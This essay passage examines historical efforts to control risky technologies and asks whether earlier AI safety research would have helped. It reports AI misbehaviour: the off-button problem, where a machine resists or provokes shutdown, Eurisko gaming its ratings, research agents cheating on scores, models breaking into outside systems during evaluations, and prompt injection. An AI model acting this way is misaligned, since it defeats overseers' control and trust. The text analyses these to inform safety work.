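David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the most famous explanation in *The social control of technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, before they know what harm it will do, but that by the time they know, it is too much a part of the economy to change easily. This is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that the effects become evident only as people build, sell and come to depend on products.

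The dilemma describes climate change well. In 1896 the world burned far less coal and oil, but Arrhenius could not have justified restricting them with a single calculation, and he welcomed the warming it predicted. When Charney's panel reported in 1979, the evidence was much better, but cars, power stations and heating systems around the world ran on fossil fuels.

The dilemma fits other cases less well. People knew in 1898, when the asbestos industry was still small, that the dust was harmful, and they did nothing. CFCs had been in refrigerators for more than 40 years when Molina and Rowland wrote, but governments still got rid of the chemicals. The dilemma therefore describes a common difficulty, not a law. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve it, but he did not think it was hopeless, and he recommended choices that people could reverse cheaply if they proved mistaken.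 In 1976, one of the advisers on swine flu suggested something similar, manufacturing the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offered an explanation based on what different groups know about a technology. He had studied nuclear missile guidance systems, and in *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie 1998) he argued that trust in a technology does not simply increase with closeness to it. The engineers who produced missile accuracy figures knew how many assumptions went into them, and the officers and officials who relied on the figures were more confident than the engineers. People outside the programme, or committed to a rival one, were also doubtful. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the confident users are in a dip, which MacKenzie called the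 *certainty trough*.

Recombinant DNA fits this pattern, since the people who raised the alarm worked at the laboratory bench and knew how little anyone understood about what the new bacteria might do. But closeness alone doesn't explain their views. James Watson, a discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause and wanted to end it by the time of the Asilomar conference, though he was still just as close to the subject. Several critics of mirror life had worked near the subject for years before they became worried. To see what could go wrong with a technology, researchers have to look for it, and they may also need to be close to the work.

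Many historians put most of the blame on companies that profit from doubt, and the asbestos industry gives them plenty of evidence. Turner Brothers tried to bury Doll's findings, and Gee and Greenberg report that cartels obstructed the spread of substitutes. The European Environment Agency reports that the American beryllium industry also paid public relations firms to dispute growing evidence that workers were falling ill at permitted levels of the metal, which is used in nuclear weapons.

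This explains the later history of asbestos better than the first 30 years. In 1906 no company needed to create doubt about Deane's report, because hardly anyone in authority had taken an interest in it. Financial interests also do not always favour doubt. American insurers had money at stake in 1918 and drew the right conclusion, though insurers later forgot this and paid out enormous sums in asbestos claims. The makers of CFCs had the same motive to delay as the asbestos companies, and held off a treaty for only 13 years. Scientists can also cause delay without being paid to. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises those who insist on very strong evidence before accepting that something is harmful.

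### How hard were these cases?

Some people suspect that AI safety is a kind of project that hardly ever succeeds. To find out, AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) looked for earlier efforts with six features:

1. **Novelty.** The danger is unlike problems that people have dealt with before.
2. **Low scientific concern.** Highly respected scientists are not very worried.
3. **Complex prediction.** The reasoning is more complicated than, for example, the basic physics of climate change.
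4. **Narrow solution.** The work would be of little use if the danger proved unreal.
5. **Little feedback.** People have one attempt, and cannot learn as they go.
6. **Early action.** Work begins at least 15 years before the predicted event.

AI Impacts wanted to know whether such efforts usually fail or whether people seldom make them. It listed four that fitted reasonably well, all concerning nuclear weapons: H. G. Wells's novel, Szilard's secret patent, Szilard's campaign for secrecy, and his letter with Einstein. Finding so few suggests that people seldom try, although AI Impacts did not claim that its search was complete.

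The table below scores the cases described here on the six features, as things stood when people first made a serious effort at control. The scores are judgements, and reasonable people could disagree with several of them. "Partly" counts as half a point.

| Effort | Novel | Low concern | Complex | Narrow solution | Little feedback | 15 years' lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos rules, 1931 | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | 1 |
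| Pause on recombinant DNA, 1974 | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | 1.5 |
| Climate treaty, 1992 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| CFC restrictions, 1978–87 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | 2.5 |
| Opposition to mirror life, from 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 4.5 |
| Drexler's call for safeguards, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |

The clearest success, the Montreal Protocol, was not a very hard case by this standard. Governments could measure ozone every year, and they tightened the treaty several times as they learned more. The original cuts, agreed in 1987, were too small, so the treaty would have failed if governments had been unable to revise it. Fighting climate change also scores low, mostly because cleaner energy is worth having for other reasons, but it has gone much worse. The score therefore omits an important factor, how much people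 have to give up.

In every case where an effort at control made progress, respected scientists were already worried. Drexler's was the only effort in the table that began without them, and nobody can say whether it would have worked because the machines were never built. Mirror life is the most informative case still in progress. It has most of the features that make control difficult, but leading scientists support the effort to control it, and so far almost nobody has a financial reason to oppose them. If they fail despite these advantages, that would be a bad sign for anyone attempting something harder. If nobody creates a mirror bacterium in the next 30 years, it will be difficult to tell whether the warning worked or creating one was too hard.

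*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, from the American policy research institute RAND, rejects secrecy as unworkable because the materials and skills are available around the world. It calls for the United States to work openly with rivals, above all China. That wide availability limits how far the physicists' example of 1940 applies. Szilard's friends could keep a result from Germany for a while because only a few laboratories could repeat the experiment.

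### What made attention quick?

Specialists responded quickly to warnings that came with a mechanism they knew how to check. Molina and Rowland provided one for ozone depletion. Berg and his colleagues hardly had to persuade anyone, because the people who needed convincing did the same experiments. Deane had sound observations but no standing among doctors. Above all, she lacked a comparison of death rates, which she said she had neither the time nor the opportunity to compile. Scientists already respected Teller, but when he gave his warning in 1959, they had only just begun to measure carbon dioxide in the air continuously.

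Action depended more on what had to be given up, and who had to give it up, than on expert attention. Biologists paused a few experiments for some months, but the countries that signed the climate treaty would have had to rebuild their energy supply, and agreement among specialists did little to make this cheaper. Even if experts attend to a danger sooner, governments may not act soon afterwards.

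This account is plausible, but five cases cannot establish it. Ozone depletion, recombinant DNA and mirror life got specialists' attention within about two years, while asbestos and climate change took decades. A yes-or-no feature assigned to each case by coin toss would have a 1 in 16 chance of perfectly separating the quick cases from the slow ones. Historians can easily think of ten features to try, and ten independent random features would have a 48% chance of including at least one that separates the cases perfectly. The quick cases are also the most recent, so perhaps scientists have become better at listening to warnings.

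The choice of cases is a further problem. People remember asbestos because it killed so many, and Asilomar because scientists are proud of it. They forget warnings that specialists ignored and that came to nothing, which makes ignoring a warning look more dangerous than it usually is. They also forget dangers that somebody fixed quietly after a private word. Pollack's call to Berg might have been forgotten in this way if Berg had said nothing more about it. A fairer test would be to collect every public warning about a technology from a single year, such as 1974, and find out what became of each. That list would include the paper on CFCs and Berg's letter, which appeared within a month of each other, along with warnings that have since been forgotten.

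## Would earlier work on AI risk have helped?

Any answer is a guess, because we can't know how the last sixty years would have gone with more AI safety researchers. A few people did start early, and their results are some evidence. It also helps to specify when the extra work would have started. Someone could have started a small research programme in 1965, when Good published his best-known paper; in 1990, after neural networks had come back into use; or in 2005, when Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute.

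### What does an early start buy?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord explained why an hour of work can be worth far more at one date than at another. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. People see distant dangers less clearly, so they are more likely to work on the wrong thing. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that another danger was worse, that regulation would have done more good, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

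Other work is more useful when it is done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, a correction helps more the sooner it comes. An hour spent recruiting may produce a hundred hours of other people's work. And some work has to be done in order, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was least sure about this last reason, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

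The sheer amount of early work would have mattered very little. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that ten researchers had worked on AI safety from 1965 to 2005:

10 researchers × 40 years = 400 person-years

If today's field has a thousand researchers, it can do the forty-year programme's 400 person-years of work in just under five months. If the early work was worth a tenth as much per hour, the programme would have saved today's field about two weeks. The case for starting early therefore has to be that the work would have let later research begin sooner, changed the field's direction or brought more people into it.

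Recruitment looks the most promising in theory. A field that grows by 20% a year is about six times as large if it starts ten years sooner. But the same growth over fifty years would make it 9,000 times as large, so that rate clearly can't last indefinitely. Ord expected growth to level off once a movement had reached the people easiest to persuade. If it levels off before the danger arrives, an earlier start only gets the field to the same size sooner.

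Deciding how long to wait also requires an estimate of when the risk will arrive. Ord concluded from Müller and Bostrom's survey that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He therefore recommended spending a decade mainly on setting direction and recruiting people, then doing more of the specific research. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that, all else being equal, people should prefer earlier work because they do not know when they will have to face each risk.

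A rough sum brings the two arguments together. Let p be the chance that the danger arrives before anyone does the later work, which would then be worthless. Let m be the value of early research in that case. If the danger arrives late, count later research as worth 1 and early research as worth 0.1, in line with Ord's guess. Early research is the better bet when

p × m + (1 − p) × 0.1 > 1 − p

If each researcher's work would have mattered equally whether the danger came early or late (m = 1), starting early made sense only if the chance of early danger, p, was above 47%. But few people would have worked on the problem if the danger came early, so each of them would probably have mattered more. If each mattered five times as much (m = 5), a 15% chance is enough. I. J. Good thought in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, so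 by his own forecast he should have wanted research to start at once. Someone who thought his forecast absurd could reasonably have waited.

### 1965, 1990 and 2005

A group that started in 1965 would already have had relevant theory to work with. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had shown in 1944 that anyone with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if maximising a numerical score, now called utility. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked what goal, if any, a given automatic controller is optimal for. Using only pencil and paper, researchers could have built on this work to study how to state a goal, how to infer one from behaviour, and whether a machine with a goal would let people switch it off.

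Scientists in 1965 could have learned very little from the machines of the time. ELIZA, which Weizenbaum published in 1966, followed a script that anyone could read, so it contained nothing hidden that needed to be made safe. No one could have studied how large trained systems acquire goals, because none existed.

By 1990 a group could have run experiments. Researchers had learned to train networks with several layers, and others were working on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They also had an example of a program cheating. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko wrote rules for making discoveries and rated how useful each rule was. One rule earned nearly the top rating by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. A few graduate students could have spent the 1990s collecting such cases and looking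 for ways to prevent them.

The small scale of AI systems in 1990 would have limited earlier work on AI risk. On the growth rates that Burden and colleagues give, leading systems used roughly a million times as much computation by 2015. Some of today's problems did not exist at the smaller scale. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that an AI system reading it will follow them. Nobody could have studied this before machines could follow instructions in ordinary language. A new group would also have been looking for funding just as the second AI winter began.

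By 2005 the main arguments were already in circulation, and researchers had one useful tool, the methods Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had published in 2000 for inferring a goal from examples of behaviour. Ng later became a prominent sceptic about the danger, so AI researchers could do relevant work without believing the warnings. The field mainly lacked people. If the grants of 2015 had arrived ten years sooner, universities could have been training specialists well before deep learning took off in 2012.

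Those specialists would have guessed wrong about which kind of AI was coming, as nearly everybody did. But they could have switched topics when the evidence changed, which is much quicker than founding a field. The case for an earlier start is therefore strongest for 2005, where it rests on recruitment and requires the least foresight. In 1990 a group could have run useful experiments but would have struggled to survive. A start in 1965 would have helped only if a few basic ideas needed decades to mature, and the best evidence on that is the work people did later.

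### What did the early researchers produce?

Some of the first work soon became outdated. According to Burden and colleagues, Yudkowsky now considers most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete. In 2004 he proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. He meant this as a design philosophy, not a blueprint, and he left open how much people would have to agree before the AI acted.

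Other results have held up better. Burden and colleagues describe one by Nate Soares and others about a machine with an off button. Suppose the machine expects 10 points from finishing its task, and its owner must decide how many points it gets for being shut down. If shutdown earns 5 points, the machine scores higher by keeping people away from the button, but if shutdown earns 15, it scores higher by misbehaving until somebody presses it.

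Setting the value at exactly 10 creates a new problem, even though it seems to solve the first. A gamble that gives 18 points half the time and nothing otherwise averages 9, so the machine would normally refuse it. With the button, the machine can provoke a shutdown whenever the gamble fails and collect 10 points instead of nothing. This raises the gamble's average to 14, so the machine takes it.

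Soares and his colleagues published this result in 2015, but it requires only the decision theory of 1944, so someone could have found it in Good's lifetime. That gives some support for starting early, though the case would be stronger if the result had led to a solution. Researchers have since proposed partial remedies, but none is generally accepted.

MIRI built much of its research around machines that choose whatever action has the highest expected score. Developers instead built language models, which first learn to predict text and have no obvious score of their own to maximise in the world. Developers could learn little from MIRI's theorems about how to train these models. By January 2024 the institute had put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it no longer expected anyone's research to succeed in time.

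That makes the programme look like a clear example of nearsightedness, but the theory has become more relevant again. Developers now use rewards to train language models to carry out long tasks. Burden and colleagues report an argument that this was always likely, because systems that pursue goals are worth more money.

A list of current problems offers a rough test of how much early writers on AI risk foresaw. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers ten failures, chosen because they are widely studied and a model in use could plausibly show them. The early writers who worried about superintelligence had discussed three of the ten, which were deception, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the score). They mainly described what to look for. Writers on computer ethics had long worried about two more, social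 bias and breaches of privacy. The other five are mostly peculiar to systems that converse, and include sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into doing something forbidden.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2015 that such descriptions were reason enough to start. Some of his readers had asked what Turing could have done about computer hacking in 1945, and suggested that he would have recommended locking the punch cards in a box. Alexander replied that the useful work was to find problems that would affect any mind of a broad type, and that nobody was trying to write a conscience for a machine sixty years ahead. He gave three examples of such problems. A machine that learns from rewards may seize control of the reward. A machine that multiplies tiny probabilities by very large gains or losses can be manipulated by anyone who promises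 or threatens something big enough. A machine may follow an order literally rather than as intended.

He gave reasons not to leave these to later researchers. A machine might behave well until it was clever enough to get away with behaving badly, so tests on weaker machines could mislead people. It might also go from human ability to far beyond it in months. Philosophy is also slow, and people had been arguing about Pascal's wager, a puzzle about tiny probabilities and huge rewards, for 345 years. Even so, he was only about 50% confident that useful research was possible in 2015, and about as confident that it should start immediately.

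His examples have a mixed record. Reward hacking turned out to be common, and it appeared in much weaker machines than the superintelligence he had in mind, so researchers could find it by experiment. Language models are much better at understanding what people mean than he feared, though they can still pursue badly chosen goals. The puzzle about tiny probabilities has not yet caused a notable problem. Philosophers have failed to solve it in 345 years, which weakens his case as much as it supports it, because another forty years of work would probably not have been enough.

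### Does cryptography show that early theory pays?

The readers who picked 1945 were unlucky in their choice of year. That September Claude Shannon, who later helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, finished a secret report on the mathematics of codes. He published a version in 1949. In it he defined *perfect secrecy*, which means that an eavesdropper who intercepts a coded message learns nothing at all about the original. He proved that this is possible only if

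H(K) ≥ H(M)

Here H measures uncertainty, K is the secret key and M is the message. In practice the key must be at least as long as the message, and the two parties must share it beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to agree on a key in public, and websites still use methods derived from theirs. Shannon's theory came 27 years earlier, so cryptography looks like a field in which someone laid the foundations decades ahead.

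The link between the two is looser than this suggests. Shannon proved that a message could be kept secret even from an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. Diffie and Hellman gave up that protection and relied on calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, take far too long to reverse. Their work owed a good deal to research done after Shannon's on which problems are hard for computers. Shannon helped mainly by proving that perfect secrecy would always need enormous keys, which gave later cryptographers a reason to look for other kinds of security. James Ellis, who had the idea of public-key cryptography in secret at the British agency GCHQ around 1970, credited a different early work, a wartime Bell report on scrambling telephone calls.

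Shannon also had the advantage of an exact definition of secrecy, which applies equally to a cipher done in pencil and one on a telephone. Nobody has an equally good definition of alignment. If MIRI had found one, it would have applied to language models too, and the change of technology would have mattered much less.

Codes did not end hacking. Intruders mostly get around them by exploiting faulty software or fooling an employee, and nobody could have fixed that software in 1945 because it did not exist yet. The comparison with codes therefore supports early work on questions that people can state without knowing what the machine will be like. Alignment has some of these, such as the off-button problem, but many of its practical problems are more like faulty software, which people can't fix before it exists.

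### Could researchers have chosen a safer kind of AI?

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thinks early attention could have done far more than solve a few problems in advance. In 2022 he described how he would expect researchers to act in a civilisation that survives advanced AI. They would keep their results private almost from the field's beginning, work out early which kinds of AI people can understand and direct, and avoid very large neural networks, whose workings are opaque even to their makers. They would treat the programs of the day as toys for sharpening their ideas. A critic objected that nobody in 1980 could have made a coherent plan with only ELIZA to go on. Bensinger replied that a species able to land on the Moon could have thought of the main concerns before deep learning arrived.

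Bensinger is probably right about the concerns, since Wiener and Good had already published several of them. Choosing the right kind of AI would have been much harder. In 1980 the obvious candidates for an understandable machine were programs that applied rules written by people. Anyone could read the rules, but the programs were not capable enough to compete. Bensinger accepts that a wiser field would have seen their limits. The field would then have needed a third method that was both understandable and powerful, and nobody has found one yet.

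Something close to a trial of his proposal has already happened. After Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book on simple neural networks in 1969, most AI researchers neglected such networks for more than a decade because they seemed not to work. Small groups kept working on them, and the method became dominant once computers were fast enough. Fear might have deterred people more than disappointment did, but it would have had to deter nearly everyone with a large computer for decades. The physicists of 1940 needed only a few laboratories to cooperate, and a war helped to persuade them. By the time it was clear which method would succeed, companies were investing heavily in it, as the Collingridge dilemma would predict.

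Another critic pointed out that someone who judged civilisation's competence in this way might also have predicted nuclear annihilation. Bensinger could reply that people were lucky, so the objection does not refute him. But it shows how hard it is to infer from a single history what a successful one would have needed.

A more modest version of his idea is easier to defend. If funders in the 1990s had paid for tools to examine what small networks were doing, researchers might have had better tools when the networks grew. This would have steered the field a little without banning anything.

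### The case for waiting

Research goes much faster once people have the thing they want to study. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether AI models could speed up alignment research as they were already speeding up the development of their successors. The study by Chen and colleagues that August gave a partial answer. They set AI agents, built on the model Claude Opus 4.8, to train the ten failures out of small language models. For each failure five agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On each test the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

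share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests, so a method scored zero overall if any one test showed no improvement. For all ten failures, their leading methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for proposals from six human researchers.

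The comparison with people favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The 28 researchers in the study had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. If agents can do even part of the work at that price, the 400 person-years of the imaginary early programme become even less valuable.

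The fixes may also have had side effects. The study rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but its checks were too coarse to catch moderate damage. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 percentage points for five of them. A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

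A more serious limit is that the agents could work only on failures for which people had already built tests, and late testing can miss important ones. When Anthropic examined how its own models had come to break into other organisations' systems during evaluations in 2026, it found that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment that severe. The agents also depended on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a technique published in 2023, and when Chen and colleagues removed the initial survey of the literature, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. That was a single run, so it only suggests that research done a few years ahead is useful, and the techniques the agents relied on most were about three years old, not decades old.

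Dario Amodei's request for more time is also, in effect, an argument for late work. In an essay of September 2026, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. A thousand researchers studying the relevant models for that long would put in 1,000 to 2,000 person-years, up to five times the total for the imaginary programme of 1965 to 2005.

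Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a year or two is far too little, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even with AI helping the researchers. He and Amodei disagree partly about whether the remaining problems have to be solved in order. If the problems can be split among many people and agents, a short delay now could replace decades of early work. If each step depends on the one before, adding people and agents will not help much, and the missed years before 2015 were a real loss. The August 2026 study cannot settle this, because its researchers chose problems that agents could attempt hundreds of times in two days.

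### Did the warnings help to start the race?

An earlier programme would also have spread the warnings earlier, and some people think the warnings did harm. The three best-known AI companies all had founders who took the danger seriously. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had discussed the risks of superintelligence in his doctoral thesis. In 2011 he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a Singularity Institute conference. According to Timelines Wiki, Thiel also funded AI safety, apparently until 2015.

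Sam Altman also left a record of his motives for starting OpenAI. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he told Elon Musk in an email that people almost certainly could not stop its development, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. The email later became public in a lawsuit between them. They announced OpenAI in December 2015. Altman said in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start it and had done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. He was partly teasing a critic, which makes the statement weaker evidence.

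Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his work on AI's risks from 2016 made the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all" more urgent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains his answer: staying out would deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. He hoped a careful company could start a "race to the top" in safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

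These records show what the founders said they wanted, though founders have reasons to give a flattering account. AI might not have developed much more slowly without their companies. Google began its own large deep-learning project in 2011, and in 2017 its researchers published the design behind today's language models. Neither step depended on a warning about superintelligence. Somebody would very likely have built large language models anyway, though perhaps some years later. Historians have similar doubts about how much Einstein's letter to Roosevelt contributed to the development of the bomb.

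If the early programme had brought dangerous AI forward by even five months, today's thousand researchers would have lost about as many person-years of work as the programme had supplied in forty years.

The same person can also contribute to both AI safety and commercial development. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and others published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. They wanted machines to learn goals that are hard to write down, a problem Wiener had raised. OpenAI later used the technique to make ChatGPT helpful enough for the public, and ChatGPT's success set off the commercial race. The technique is one of the most widely used products of alignment research, and it is unclear whether it has made people safer.

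Acting early with good intentions can make things worse if the plan is bad. Writing within days of OpenAI's launch, Alexander (2015) imagines in *Should AI Be Open?* that the elites of the 1910s and 1920s had read Wells and begun to think seriously about atomic bombs. They worry that one country will monopolise the weapon, so they fund research, find a design that anyone can build at home, and send every household the instructions. Alexander feared that OpenAI's promise to share its work would have a similar effect. OpenAI later stopped publishing the details of its best models, so the promise was easier to reverse than he feared.

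Someone who warned about advanced AI in 1965 or 1990 would have faced the same difficulty. Good and the founders of the Singularity Institute had wanted somebody to build it. Their descriptions of its power attracted people, and they could not control what those people did next.

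## Did physicists and other outside scientists have good reason to do that work?

Even if earlier work on AI risk would have helped only a little, somebody may have had a duty to do it. The physicists Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek and the computer scientist Russell came close to saying so in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, published in spring 2014, when the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. They told a joke that Russell also used in his slides, about aliens announcing their arrival. In this version, people reply "OK, call us when you get here". They also complained that "little serious research" on the subject was going on outside non-profit institutes, of which they named four.

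### Who has asked physicists to act?

The four authors wrote that "all of us" should consider what to do, without singling out physicists. A version of the article that Wei quotes in *We should take Skynet seriously* adds "not only scientists, industrialists and generals". The authors also had an interest in the answer. According to the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014), all of them except Wilczek sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the four institutes. Tegmark had co-founded another, the Future of Life Institute. Their interest doesn't make their complaint false, and these roles put them in a good position to know how little research there was.

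They used physics only once in their argument, when they wrote that no physical law rules out arrangements of particles that compute better than a human brain. A physicist can say this with authority, but it means only that superintelligence is possible. It doesn't establish when superintelligence might arrive or give any reason to expect harm.

Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, had been warning about new technologies for longer. His 2003 book *Our Final Century* grew out of talks on scientific responsibility and arms control, as he explained in Vision's *Our Fragile Future*. io9 reports that he gave humanity about a 50% chance of surviving until the next century. The press focused on threats other than AI. Turney's 2003 review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, was headlined "How a bored teenager could destroy the planet".

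Rees's *Dark Material* (2006), a lecture in memory of Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had resigned from Los Alamos, called for "latter-day counterparts of Jo Rotblat" among biologists, computer experts and environmentalists as well as physicists. But Rees also called information technology "environmentally and socially benign", and the computer danger he had in mind was an attack by a lone fanatic. Anyone who took his advice in 2006 would probably have worked on bioterrorism. He later helped found the Cambridge centre. By 2015, in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, he thought the AI field already needed guidelines for "responsible innovation", which leaves much of the job to AI researchers.

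The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, is the clearest case of physicists doing the work themselves. Within about a year, it held the Puerto Rico meeting and invited researchers to apply for grants. The physicist Anthony Aguirre now runs it. In March 2023, the institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to TIME.

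None of these people accuses the physicists of 1965 or 1995 of neglecting a duty. That accusation is a reconstruction that applies a complaint made in 2014 to people who had never heard it. Geoffrey Hinton comes closest to a confession. Asked what he would have done differently, he said in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) that he wished he had worried about the existential threat sooner, but had "always thought superintelligence was a long way off". Hinton had just won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and his first reaction was that he didn't do physics. He trained as a psychologist and spent his career in AI, so his regret is about his delay as an AI researcher, not as an outside scientist.

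Requests addressed specifically to physicists are recent and fairly mild. In 2020 Savannah Thais, a physicist who works on machine learning, argued in *Physicists Must Engage with AI Ethics, Now* that physicists were helping to advance AI and could not separate themselves from its effects, though she treated human-level AI as far off. In November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park to discuss AI safety, Keith Burnett of the Institute of Physics wrote in Physics World's *What role should physicists play in AI safety?* that physicists had "a special contribution to make". He was mostly concerned with misinformation, bias and unequal access.

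More than 20 physicists met in Santa Barbara in December 2025 to discuss AI. Their summary, *AI and the Research–Education Environment of Physics* (Thais, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026), deals mainly with the value of physics, doctoral training and scientific publishing. It cites the Manhattan Project as a warning about international competition but does not mention loss of control over AI. Many physicists now encounter AI mainly as a tool. One told APS News that AI had cut a coding task from four or five hours to 10 or 15 minutes (*How are physicists feeling about AI?*, 2026).

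### What could physicists offer?

Physicists had a tradition of public responsibility and institutions to support it. In 1955 Rotblat encouraged the philosopher Bertrand Russell to prepare a manifesto on nuclear weapons, and Einstein signed it a week before he died. The signers said they spoke as "members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt". One of them was Joliot-Curie, who had refused to keep fission research secret in 1939.

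The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the Nova Scotia village of that name. During the 1960s the conferences let American and Soviet scientists talk when their governments had few formal channels. Rees thinks these contacts made it easier to reach the partial test ban of 1963 and the later treaty on missile defences. Meanwhile the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* used a clock on its cover to show the public how close its editors thought the world was to disaster.

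Physicists' tradition of working against one danger gave them practice in explaining a technical danger to the public, and contacts on both sides of the Cold War. AI researchers had far less of both. But the tradition did not by itself oblige later physicists to work against every other danger.

Another argument for involving outside scientists is their independence. In his *Banquet speech* (2024), Hinton said that companies driven by short-term profits would not make safety their top priority. He had left Google the year before so that he could speak freely, whereas a cosmologist at a university can criticise Google without having to resign. Burnett hoped that physicists could put "political, financial or national interests aside".

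This argument is stronger today than it would have been for most of the period. In 1965 there was hardly an AI industry to be independent of. Much of the field's money came from the American military, which also paid for a good deal of physics. The independence is also shrinking. Thais and her colleagues report a significant trend of AI companies hiring people with physics doctorates. An institute led by physicists can also have ties to the industry. Elon Musk, who started an AI company in 2023, was an adviser to the Future of Life Institute when it published its letter that year.

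Some physics methods suit AI well. Physicists often study systems whose parts are simple but whose overall behaviour is not, and a trained neural network is such a system. A talk to the American Physical Society, *Designing Responsible AI*, suggests that physicists could measure models rigorously and test hypotheses about how they work, instead of only scoring their answers.

Experience with arms control may carry over less well to AI. In a lecture to the same society, *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, Glaser (2025) asked whether methods for verifying nuclear agreements could help robots to guarantee their good intentions. His slides explain that this is difficult because AI is spread throughout the economy and the same code can serve civilian and military purposes. Nuclear equipment, by contrast, is uncommon in daily life, and inspectors can often tell whether it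 is civilian or military.

Physicists also helped to create the technology. In the early 1980s John Hopfield, who had begun his career studying solids, designed a network of simple units that are each either on (1) or off (0). He gave the network an energy, much as physicists do for the atoms in a magnet:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Here sᵢ is the state of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs of different units, counted in both orders. A unit switches if that lowers the energy, so the network settles into a state where no single switch would lower the energy further. Hopfield set the connection strengths so that the stored patterns were such states. Given a damaged image, the network would settle into the complete one.

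Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, who had started out as a physicist, then made the switching partly random, using a rule from statistical physics:

probability of a state ∝ e^(−E/T)

T acts as the temperature. The network stays close to its low-energy states when T is low and visits higher-energy states more often as T rises. The Boltzmann machine could learn from a set of images and produce new ones like them.

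Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work. Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024) says these designs laid the foundations for later machine learning. Today's language models use neither design directly, and psychologists and computer scientists supplied many of the other ideas behind them, so the models' origins are only partly in physics.

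Both men used the occasion to warn about AI. Hopfield called recent advances "very unnerving", according to CGTN's *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create* (2024). Niemann, Borenstein and O'Brien report that he compared AI with nuclear energy and work on viruses, which can help or harm, and mentioned Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which a physicist's invention accidentally ends the world. He had already signed the March 2023 letter, as Aguirre (2024) notes in *FLI Statement on Nobel Prize Winners*.

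### Causing a danger and being able to reduce it

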